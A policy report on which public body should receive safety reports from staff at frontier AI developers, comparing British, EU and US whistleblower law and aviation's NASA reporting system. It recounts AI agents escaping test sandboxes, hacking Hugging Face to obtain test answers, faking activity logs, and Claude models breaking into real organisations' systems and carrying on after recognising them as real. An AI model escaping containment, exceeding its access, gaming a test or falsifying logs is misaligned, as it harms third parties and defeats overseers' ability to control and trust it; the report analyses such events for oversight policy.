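# Choosing the public body that receives safety reports from staff at frontier AI developers

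## How tiered disclosure works and why the named recipient matters

Whistleblower law protects workers from punishment by their employer when they report danger or wrongdoing. In Britain, the European Union and many other places, the protection depends on whom the worker tells. Workers who report to their employer have to meet few conditions. Those who report to a public body named in law may have to meet a few more, and those who go to the press or the public have to meet the most. This arrangement is called tiered disclosure, and the public body is called the designated recipient.

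Choosing a recipient is easy in aviation or banking, because a regulator already has power over the companies. It is harder for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many countries have no regulator with legal authority over how these companies develop their models, so a worker who wants to report a danger outside the company may have no legally designated recipient.

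### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The firings followed a July incident in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, which runs a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR.

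Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave for firing him, which it gave orally, was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said or when, and "talking to METR was my job", he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reprinted. Balesni was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that he took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property and denied it. OpenAI told Wang that it fired her over her access to an executive's email. She says the company had given her that access for recruiting work and failed to remove it when she asked.

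OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking up. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes a statement from the company's research leaders, who wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described. The fullest account of the investigation is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times published as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI was looking for the source of a press leak about the design of its models. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some of them had set messages to disappear in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and METR had hired him to help read the logs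 of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. All three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. OpenAI has not described the information it believes the three mishandled, and they say they never received a written explanation. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to the company on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The lawmakers called them "apparent whistleblowers", but the researchers describe their contacts with outsiders as ordinary work.

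OpenAI's first statement, reproduced in Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accused the three of handling information "outside established company procedures". In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the company was still developing its policies for the METR investigation as the work went on, and they urge OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Whoever is right, people whose job was to talk to outsiders about safety either did not know, or disagreed with their employer about, which outsiders they could tell, what they could tell them and through which channel.

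Clearer company rules would help with that, but the company would still be in charge of the channel. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other private evaluators to work inside the company. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that apply to one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo cannot publish anything that rests on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported that Apollo's evaluators may discuss confidential matters only with staff whom OpenAI has authorised, and that formal conversations must leave a record. By early December the two organisations were arguing in public about access. Apollo's Alex Meinke complained that OpenAI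 was not giving evaluators what it had promised, and OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the plan.

Terms like these may work for an audit, but they don't suit a worker who thinks management is hiding something, because management decides who may speak. The law establishes a designated recipient's role, so an employer cannot withdraw it.

### Staff reports and company filings

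A staff safety report is a concern about danger or wrongdoing raised by someone who works for or with a developer. It differs from an incident report that the law requires the company to file. The two are easy to confuse because both may concern the same event and both may reach the government.

California separates company filings from protected staff reports. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up one mechanism for reporting critical safety incidents and another for companies' assessments of catastrophic risk, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Staff who want protection against retaliation have a different list of recipients, starting with the state's Attorney General. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the whistleblower rules as a way of enforcing the law's transparency duties.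 On that view, a staff report is partly a check on the company's filing, because it can reveal what the company left out.

The Hugging Face incident is an example, if the House Democrats' letter is accurate. Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, the lawmakers wrote, citing The New York Times. Executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter from the same group's leader did not mention the warnings. The employees' warning was a staff safety report, made to their employer before the breach. An incident filing would normally come afterward, and managers would choose its contents. To take their warning outside the company, the two employees would have needed to know who could receive it and whether they would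 keep their jobs.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the letter's two main complaints. Broad confidentiality agreements stopped staff from voicing concerns, and ordinary whistleblower law did little to help because it protected reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The signatories asked the companies to promise, among other things, an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent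 expert organisation. Companies would have been voluntarily granting something close to what tiered disclosure provides by law.

The second complaint is about a serious risk to the public that breaks no existing law. British law deals with such complaints better than most countries' laws do.

### The British tiers

Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, which Parliament added in 1998, sets two tests for a worker's report. First, the information must be of the right kind, which makes the report a "qualifying disclosure". Second, the worker must make the report to a permitted person and meet the conditions attached to that person. A report that passes both tests is a "protected disclosure", and the employer may not punish the worker for it.

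**The information.** Section 43B sets the first step. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest, and that it tends to show at least one kind of failure from a list:

- a criminal offence
- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

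The government's guidance for recipients, *Whistleblowing*, published in April 2026, adds sexual harassment. The failure can be past, present or likely in the future.

Danger to health or safety is listed separately from breach of a legal obligation, so a worker who reports a danger does not have to identify a broken law. This closes much, though probably not all, of the gap the 2024 signatories complained about. A worker worried about the theft of a model, or about its use to manipulate an election, would have to connect the worry to health or safety or to another entry on the list. The word "likely" also leaves room for argument about disasters that are improbable but enormous. A worker could answer that the text requires danger to be likely, which is less than requiring harm to be likely.

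Two other rules suit the AI industry. The failure may occur in any country, which matters when a London office belongs to an American company, and agency workers and many contractors count as workers. But a disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits an offence by making it, which could exclude someone who passes on officially secret test results.

**The employer.** Section 43C protects a qualifying disclosure to the employer without further conditions. If the employer has authorised a procedure for telling someone outside the company, a worker who uses it is treated as having told the employer. A developer in London could authorise its staff to take concerns to METR, and a qualifying disclosure made that way would have the easiest protection available. A message to the same person at METR outside the procedure would not have section 43C protection. A dispute over "unsanctioned channels"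 like the one at OpenAI would have legal consequences under this rule if the messages were qualifying disclosures.

Workers can also tell a lawyer while taking legal advice, again without further conditions.

In Britain, a designated recipient is called a **prescribed person**. A minister's order names each body and describes the matters on which it may receive reports. Under section 43F, the worker must reasonably believe that the failure falls within those matters and that the information and any allegation in it are substantially true. The worker does not have to report to the employer first, show any fear of retaliation or prove that reporting externally was reasonable.

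Receiving a report is a separate job from deciding whether the employer punished the worker for it. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, can receive protected disclosures but has no enforcement role under whistleblowing law, according to its *Whistleblowing and whistleblowers*. A worker who loses a job over a report takes the case to an employment tribunal, which must decide whether the worker's belief was reasonable but need not decide whether an AI model is dangerous.

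**Anyone else.** Section 43G covers newspapers, campaign groups, private evaluators and any public body that no order names for the matter. The worker must again reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and must not be acting for personal gain. Then the worker needs one of three justifications:

1. a reasonable belief that the employer will retaliate against a report made to the employer or to a prescribed person
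2. where no prescribed person covers the matter, a reasonable belief that the employer route would probably lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence
3. an earlier report of substantially the same information to the employer or to a prescribed person

Even then, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. A tribunal considers who received the information, how serious the failure is, whether it is continuing or likely to happen, and whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidentiality that the employer owed to somebody else. If the worker had already made a report, the tribunal also considers what the earlier recipient did about it or might reasonably have done. If that recipient was the employer, the tribunal considers whether the worker followed the authorised procedure.

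Section 43H removes the need for one of the three justifications when the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". It offers less protection for reports of catastrophic risk than it appears to, because the Act does not define the phrase and the government's guidance leaves tribunals to interpret it case by case. The failure must also actually be exceptionally serious, since the section omits the usual "reasonably believes" wording on this point. A worker who was reasonable but wrong about the seriousness would have to rely on section 43G instead.

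Section 43J voids any contract clause in so far as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A confidentiality agreement like those the 2024 signatories described would be void to that extent in Britain. But for the disclosure to be protected, the worker must still have chosen a permitted recipient and met the conditions.

### When no order covers the danger

If no prescribed person's matters include the danger, the middle tier is unavailable for that report. The worker can tell the employer or a lawyer, but a disclosure to anyone else, including a government body with excellent technical staff, is subject to the rules for wider disclosure. The table shows what changes for a worker who sends a qualifying disclosure to such a body.

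| What the worker must satisfy | An order names the body for this matter | No order does |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable belief that the information is substantially true | Yes | Yes |
| Reasonable belief that the matter is within the body's remit | Yes | No |
| No purpose of personal gain | No | Yes |
| Feared retaliation, feared concealment, an earlier report, or an exceptionally serious failure | No | Yes, one of them |
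| Disclosure reasonable in all the circumstances | No | Yes |

In a hypothetical case, a tester at a developer's London office finds that a new model gives usable help with making a dangerous pathogen, and that the filters meant to block such answers fail one time in five. Managers plan to release the model in ten days, and we assume that no law requires them to fix the filters first. Her results still tend to show a likely danger to people's health, so reporting them can be a qualifying disclosure. She wants to send them to a technical institute, a government body that tests AI models and gives advice but cannot give developers orders.

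Suppose first that a minister's order names the institute as a recipient for reports about risks to public safety from the development of AI models. She can send it the results that afternoon. To be protected, she must reasonably believe that the results are substantially true and that they concern the matters in the order. Her protection doesn't depend on whether her managers would have fixed the problem themselves.

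Now suppose no order covers the matter. She sends the same results to the same officials, but the institute is now legally an outsider, and she needs a justification. If she told her manager on Monday and wrote to the institute on Thursday, her earlier report supplies the justification, and the question becomes whether she acted reasonably. The seriousness of the danger helps her, and so does her choice of a government body over a newspaper. The company's lawyers would reply that three days gave the company too little time to respond, that she skipped a step in its procedure, or that the results included data the company had promised an outside laboratory to keep confidential. She could also rely on exceptional seriousness, but she would then have to persuade the tribunal that the danger met that standard even if the company had delayed the release and nobody had been harmed.

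She might well win. But she has to decide on Thursday, and the tribunal will rule only after she has lost her job. A cautious person in her position may stay silent or report only through the internal channel, and then the institute learns nothing before the release.

The worker could partly get around this by sending the results to a prescribed person with a related remit, such as workplace safety. Section 43F depends on her reasonable belief about the body's remit, so it could protect her even if she were mistaken. But her technical report about a pathogen would then go to officials who may have no authority over AI development and nobody trained to read it.

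The gap affects the government as well as the worker. Most prescribed persons must publish each year how many disclosures they received and how many they decided to take further action on, which can include referring a report to another body. If no body is prescribed for AI development, no such count exists for it, and a minister has no easy way to learn whether staff are raising concerns.

### Europe and the United States

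The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 also has tiers, but makes it easier to move from the first to the second. Member states must encourage workers to report internally where that can work, but a worker may go straight to an external authority and keep full protection. To keep protection when going public, the worker must have reported externally, with or without an internal report first, and received no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. A worker can go public without waiting if they have good reason to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an external report would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success.

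That last exception gives governments a reason to care about the quality of the recipient, because in the EU a body's inability to act on reports can give a worker legal grounds to go to the press. The directive requires every member state to designate authorities, so a worker is less likely than in Britain to find no recipient in the middle tier. Its main weakness is its scope, which covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including acts that defeat the purpose of the rules, but has no general category for danger to health or safety. How much it covers in AI therefore depends on what the EU's AI Act requires of developers. The European Commission's AI Office has opened its own channel for reports about that law.

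American statutes tend instead to list permitted recipients and let the worker choose among them in any order. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. Congress, follows this pattern. A worker could report to a regulatory official, the Attorney General, any regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or a supervisor or colleague with power to deal with the problem. The conditions are the same for every recipient. The bill covers failures to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" as well as violations of federal law, so it would cover dangers that involve no breach of law. Complaints of retaliation would go to the Secretary of Labor, and then to a federal court if the Secretary had not ruled within 180 days. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the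 bill's sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, and it was still pending in November 2026.

California's SB 53, which is already law, follows the same pattern. The California Legislature's summary lists the recipients as the state Attorney General, any federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Neither list includes the press or a private evaluator such as METR, so a worker who reported to one of those would need to find protection elsewhere.

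The lack of an AI regulator harms the worker less under a list like this, because an attorney general exists either way. A tester in San Francisco with the same pathogen results could send them to California's Attorney General on the first day. She would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger reached the law's catastrophic threshold, which Sayidali and colleagues give as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. She would be protected even if no one in the Attorney General's office could assess the results or had the power to delay the release.

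## Sorting the reports and setting the tests for a recipient

The tester's warning can delay the release only if somebody in government reads her results, checks them and acts. Who can do this depends on what the worker is reporting. Four hypothetical staff safety reports, A to D, cover much of the range, and later sections use them to test each candidate body.

### Four reports

In Report A, an evaluator says that her company's published safety results are misleading. The company tested how well five versions of a model could help with cyberattacks and published only the lowest score, which came from a version it never sold.

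In Report B, a researcher says that a model still in training can carry out most of an attack on a power grid without human help. Managers have seen the results and are continuing the training. They have set no release date, and no law requires them to stop or to tell anyone.

In Report C, a security engineer says that hundreds of contractors can copy the weights of the company's best model. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's controls. The access logs show large transfers by an account that he suspects a foreign state controls, but he cannot prove it.

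In Report D, an engineer says that a model got onto the internet during a test, broke into another organisation's computers and copied some of its data. The company closed the gap and told no one, not even the affected organisation.

All four have some basis in real disputes. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking California's frontier AI law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI replied that it was complying and clarified a statement in the model's safety report (Fortune, 2026). An outside group has to argue from what a company publishes, whereas the evaluator in Report A has seen the other four scores.

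Report B describes a danger that is not illegal, like many of the risks the 2024 signatories feared. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, written before SB 53 passed, gives an example similar to the pathogen tester's case. California's general whistleblower statute would not protect the employee in that example unless the company had broken a law or regulation.

On Report C, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) pointed to several basic protections for model weights, including controlling access and detecting insider threats. Outsiders could not tell whether the leading developers used them.

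### The containment incidents of summer 2026

Report D is the closest to recent events, starting with the Hugging Face hack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI said that its own AI agents had carried it out. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes how the break-in began during a test in which OpenAI's researchers were measuring how well two models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. The researchers turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents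 were using inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 joined the attack.

The news led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three incidents found in that search in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. The model recognised that the company was real and carried on. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

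The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic found all three by 24 July and tried to notify the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic and OpenAI both eventually disclosed their incidents, so the silence in Report D is invented. But if Anthropic had said nothing, its victims would probably have learned of the break-ins only from someone who worked at Anthropic or Irregular.

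Even a company that discloses an incident may take weeks to do so. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health services portal. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. During those 30 days, an employee who knew about the incident and thought the government should be told would have been in much the same position as the engineer in Report D.

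The engineer could not assume that the company had broken a law by keeping quiet. Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack was a "critical safety incident" that OpenAI had to report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. Three of the four categories in those laws require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. OpenAI has since asked California for a broader law that would require developers to monitor models for such conduct during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI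 safety laws*.

Older laws may apply instead. In The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents*, Alexander Martin raises possible criminal liability for computer misuse and notes that British and European data protection rules would typically require a company to notify regulators of such a breach. The engineer might therefore have several authorities to choose from, none of which is responsible for AI.

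### Five jobs

A report may need people in government to do up to five things:

1. Receive it and protect the source.
2. Assess it technically.
3. Compel the company to hand over evidence.
4. Order a remedy.
5. Refer it to another body that can do what the recipient cannot.

Every report needs the first. The table shows what the other four would involve.

| Report | Assess | Compel | Order | Refer |
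|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: misleading results | Compare the published score with the other four | All test records, and messages about which score to publish | A correction, perhaps a fine | To a consumer or financial regulator, if customers or investors relied on the score |
| B: dangerous model, no law broken | Repeat the tests | Access to the unreleased model | Tighter controls or a pause, if any law allows it | To security agencies, or to ministers if no body has the power to act |
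| C: poorly secured weights | Review the company's security | Access logs and lists of account holders | Limits on who can copy the weights | To a counter-intelligence service, immediately |
| D: undisclosed break-in | Reconstruct what the model did | Complete test logs, before anyone deletes them | Notice to the victim and a repair | To the police, a data protection authority or the victim's government |

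Report A is fairly easy to assess, since an official with the five scores could see the problem. Report D is harder to assess than it looks. Anthropic reconstructed its incidents from transcripts that include the models' own reasoning, and The Record pointed out that Anthropic's earlier research had found such reasoning often hides how a model reached its decision. In the OpenAI case, METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, so an official who trusted the logs could misjudge what happened.

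The Hugging Face investigation also shows why a recipient might need to compel evidence. OpenAI limited the investigators from METR and Redwood Research to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively the company had investigated and repaired the failure. An engineer making Report D would want answers to those questions. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities often cannot know which details they need until after a serious event, so they need powers to investigate as well as a fixed reporting form.

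OpenAI's response to a later incident suggests what a useful order might contain. On 20 September an agent in training got out of its sandbox and sent questions to another company's chatbot. Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models to use tools until it had fixed the flaw, and abandoned the model involved. According to Mediafax, it also added two independent blocks, either of which should prevent a repeat. Part of the fault lay in the procedure for responding to alerts, which an order dealing only with the software would have missed. A reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but more than two hours passed before anyone stopped the run.

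Referral can be optional or compulsory. Under California's statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services "may" pass on staff reports. A duty to refer would require the recipient to send each report to the body able to act on it. Arnold and Llerena warn that if company filings stay inside a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting but gets little of the benefit. The same applies to staff reports, and delay would do the most harm with Report C, because someone could be copying the weights while the report waits.

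### Eight tests

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, list four characteristics that a government body needs if developers are to send it safety information. It must be able to keep the information secure, understand it, respond to it with adequate resources and legal authority, and do so impartially. A recipient of staff reports needs all of these. It also has to deal with a source who may lose a job for reporting and who can always decide to stay silent. Adding that, and splitting up the broader items, gives eight tests:

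1. **Competence:** does the body have legal authority over how companies develop AI models, including dangers that break no law?
2. **Expertise:** do its staff, or people it can call on quickly, have the technical skill to check the claim?
3. **Powers:** can it demand evidence and order the company to act?
4. **Independence:** can it pursue a report that ministers or developers would prefer it to drop?
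5. **Secure handling:** can it protect dangerous technical details, trade secrets and the worker's name?
6. **Capacity:** does it have enough people and money to act in time?
7. **Reach:** can it obtain evidence and obedience from a developer based abroad?
8. **Staff trust:** would people who work at a developer actually use it?

Competence and powers are easy to confuse. A prosecutor may have strong powers to demand documents, but only when investigating a breach of the law. Those powers might be enough for Report A if a law forbids misleading safety claims, but they would not help with Report B because there would be no breach to investigate.

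The recipient has to be independent of ministers as well as companies. Report B could be unwelcome to a minister who is asking developers to invest in the country, or whose department is buying their models.

Report B also raises a problem under American trade secret law. LawAI explains that the Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a worker disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The researcher in Report B suspects no violation, so her employer could bring a claim against her if she sent the results to the government. LawAI suggests that if companies are worried about trade secrets, legislators could protect reports like hers only when they go to a designated office that can keep them secure. A more secure recipient could therefore make it politically easier to protect more reports.

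*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which is about checking whether countries are complying with a treaty, contains the most elaborate plan for protecting a source. Every employee would have to visit a building that the inspecting body had physically secured, and stay for the same length of time, so that the employer could not tell who had reported something. The plan would be impractical for a very large company. A national recipient could offer the secure building without the compulsory visits, but then the engineer in Report C might have to explain where he had been.

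The recipient needs enough staff to handle the reports it gets. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that critics consider its whistleblower office, with 30 to 50 employees, badly understaffed. A recipient for frontier AI would cover only a few companies and should get far fewer tips, so it could be a small office, provided that somebody there can understand a difficult report on the day it arrives.

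Reach matters because the developer, the worker and the victim may be in different countries. When an agent from OpenAI, an American company, entered an Australian government portal, the government had no OpenAI headquarters in Australia to inspect. A body without reach can still ask a foreign counterpart for help, if the law lets them exchange confidential information. Arnold and Llerena point to a provision of the EU's AI Act that allows confidentiality agreements with countries outside the EU for this purpose.

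Beri and Baker have some evidence on staff trust from 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers since 1970. Doubt that anyone would act had discouraged the person from reporting in 12 of the 17 cases where they could tell. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of all 30 cases. Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside the organisation, and at least 83 percent made their final report to someone outside it. This is a small sample of famous cases in which everyone eventually reported, so it cannot show how many people stayed silent or what would have persuaded them to speak. But it suggests that a recipient with a reputation for doing nothing would lose reports even if the law protected every worker who sent one.

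### What the existing guidance asks for

In July 2026 Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, set out requirements for agencies that receive reports about AI. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, published the guide together. It asks for the following:

- The agency must have technical AI expertise, or ready access to it.
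- It must keep both the information and the worker's identity confidential, and offer a way to report anonymously.
- It must regularly publish anonymised figures on how many cases it received, how they ended and how long they took.
- Independent fact-finders must oversee investigations, with clear deadlines and a chance for the worker to contribute.
- It must acknowledge each report and later give the worker substantive feedback, both by fixed deadlines. Ganz and Koch cite the EU directive's limits of seven days and three months.

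Ganz and Koch add that having an agency with the power to act on reports is as important as protecting the people who make them. They do not specify what those powers should be, and their list does not cover independence from ministers or jurisdiction over foreign developers.

AIWI is an advocacy body that lobbies for stronger whistleblower laws and helps insiders find lawyers and money. Koch runs it, and both Koch and Ganz advised the EU's AI Office on its reporting channel, so they helped shape one of the candidate recipients. Their requirements are sensible and come mostly from general whistleblowing standards, but they are not findings about what works in AI. The available data can't confirm Ganz and Koch's claim that the primary deterrent to whistleblowing is the belief that nothing will happen. In Beri and Baker's sample, that belief was present in at least 12 cases, fear of retaliation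 in at least 13 and social pressure in at least 14, but too many cases were unclear to rank the three.

The three-month deadline may be reasonable for Report A. For Report B, the company could finish training the model in that time, and for Report C even a seven-day wait for an acknowledgement would be too long.

The California report came from a different kind of group. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, around the time he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. Academics and policy researchers wrote it, and they took no position on particular legislation. On whistleblowers, Bommasani and colleagues mostly set out the choices open to lawmakers:

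- **Who gets protection.** Covering contractors and other third parties would improve accountability, but developers might have to set up more reporting channels.
- **What they may report.** Lawmakers could consider protecting good-faith reports of risks that break no law, such as a company releasing a model in breach of its own safety policy.
- **Where the reports go.** Possible recipients include the company's board and a designated government body. A clear and secure process, perhaps with anonymity, could serve accountability while limiting the exposure of trade secrets and the misuse of dangerous information.

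Bommasani and colleagues did not say which government body should receive the reports, and they deliberately left out enforcement and the effect of confidentiality agreements. Elsewhere they wrote that companies could give the government sensitive commercial information at little risk if the government could assure them of good information security. That makes secure handling a condition for the whole arrangement. They advised sharing reports of harm from AI already in use with agencies that have authority and expertise in the relevant field, which also makes sense for staff reports such as C and D.

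### Where the tests conflict

Expertise in frontier models is hard to acquire without working closely with the companies that build them. Kolt and colleagues note that some developers promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. The UK AI Security Institute gained much from such arrangements, but an institute that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid upsetting the companies that grant it.

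The UK AI Security Institute may also be involved in an event that a worker wants to report. On 5 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had interacted with real internet services outside the scope of its task during a cybersecurity test. The institute was running the test and had allowed the model internet access, according to Zengin Okay (2026), in *OpenAI, yapay zeka modellerinin dış testlerde belirlenen sınırların dışına çıktığını açıkladı*. This doesn't show that the institute did anything improper. But if an OpenAI employee had reported the incident to the institute, it would have been judging its own test. The institute could bar staff who work with a developer from handling reports about that developer, and send any report about its own tests to another body. The first rule would be hard to keep because few experts are available.

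Secrecy can also damage staff trust. When Fortune asked California's Attorney General about the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint, the office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Prosecutors have good reasons for this, and an intelligence agency handling Report C would probably reveal even less. But the worker can't tell whether a secret investigation is happening at all. A recipient could at least tell her that it had read her report and whether it had referred the matter.

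Anonymity makes reports harder to check. An official assessing Report B would want to ask the researcher how she ran the tests, so an anonymous channel needs a way to send questions back. If only six people at the company have seen the results, a demand for those results could reveal that one of them talked. The recipient could instead ask for the results of every dangerous-capability test that year, which would protect her better but take longer.

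One body does not have to do all five jobs, and whether the recipient should also be the enforcer is a separate decision. A recipient with little technical skill can hire outside experts, as Ganz and Koch's wording allows, and one without the power to give orders can refer a report to a body that has it. Both arrangements make secure handling harder, because each extra person who sees the report makes a leak more likely. The first recipient has to keep the report secure itself, and it has to earn the worker's trust before any other body can help.

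## Deciding whether the recipient should also enforce: evidence from other industries

A designated recipient may enforce the law against companies itself, or it may only receive reports, analyse them and pass them on. A recipient that enforces can demand documents as soon as it has read a report. Because it doesn't have to refer the case, it avoids a delay and fewer people learn the worker's name.

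But workers may avoid a body that can punish them or their colleagues. The engineer in Report D, who says that a model broke into another organisation's computers during a test, may have set up that test himself. Enforcement staff also tend to start by asking which rule the company broke. In Report B, about a dangerous model still in training, the company broke no rule, so staff could close the case.

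American aviation, nuclear power and finance differ in whether the body that receives reports also enforces the rules. In aviation, NASA receives the reports and another agency enforces the rules. In nuclear power and finance, the regulator does both, although a nuclear worker who loses a job over a report takes that complaint to another agency.

### Aviation: a recipient without enforcement powers

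On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way into Dulles airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

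The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, set up a reporting programme in 1975. It then asked NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's reason, which was that "its regulatory and enforcement roles would discourage the aviation community" from trusting the programme. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA's rules and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how it handles a report:

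1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a form. A strip at the top carries the person's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen the form within five working days.
3. If it describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Justice Department and the FAA. If it describes an accident, NASA sends it to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. In both cases the name stays on.
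4. If it describes any other urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts whoever can fix the problem.
5. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date, keeps no copy of it and destroys the original report.
6. Selected reports go into a public database without names.

The FAA promises not to ask NASA for reports and not to use them for enforcement, except where they concern crimes or accidents. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if the mistake was inadvertent, the person has had no violation in the past five years, and the report reached NASA within ten days. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents and cases that show a lack of competence. The FAA wrote in 2021 that NASA had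 never breached the system's confidentiality.

NASA's aviation reporting system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. Many alerts concern small things. After one, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. The number of reports is not a pure measure of trust, because the ten-day rule gives any pilot who may have broken a rule a reason to file. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

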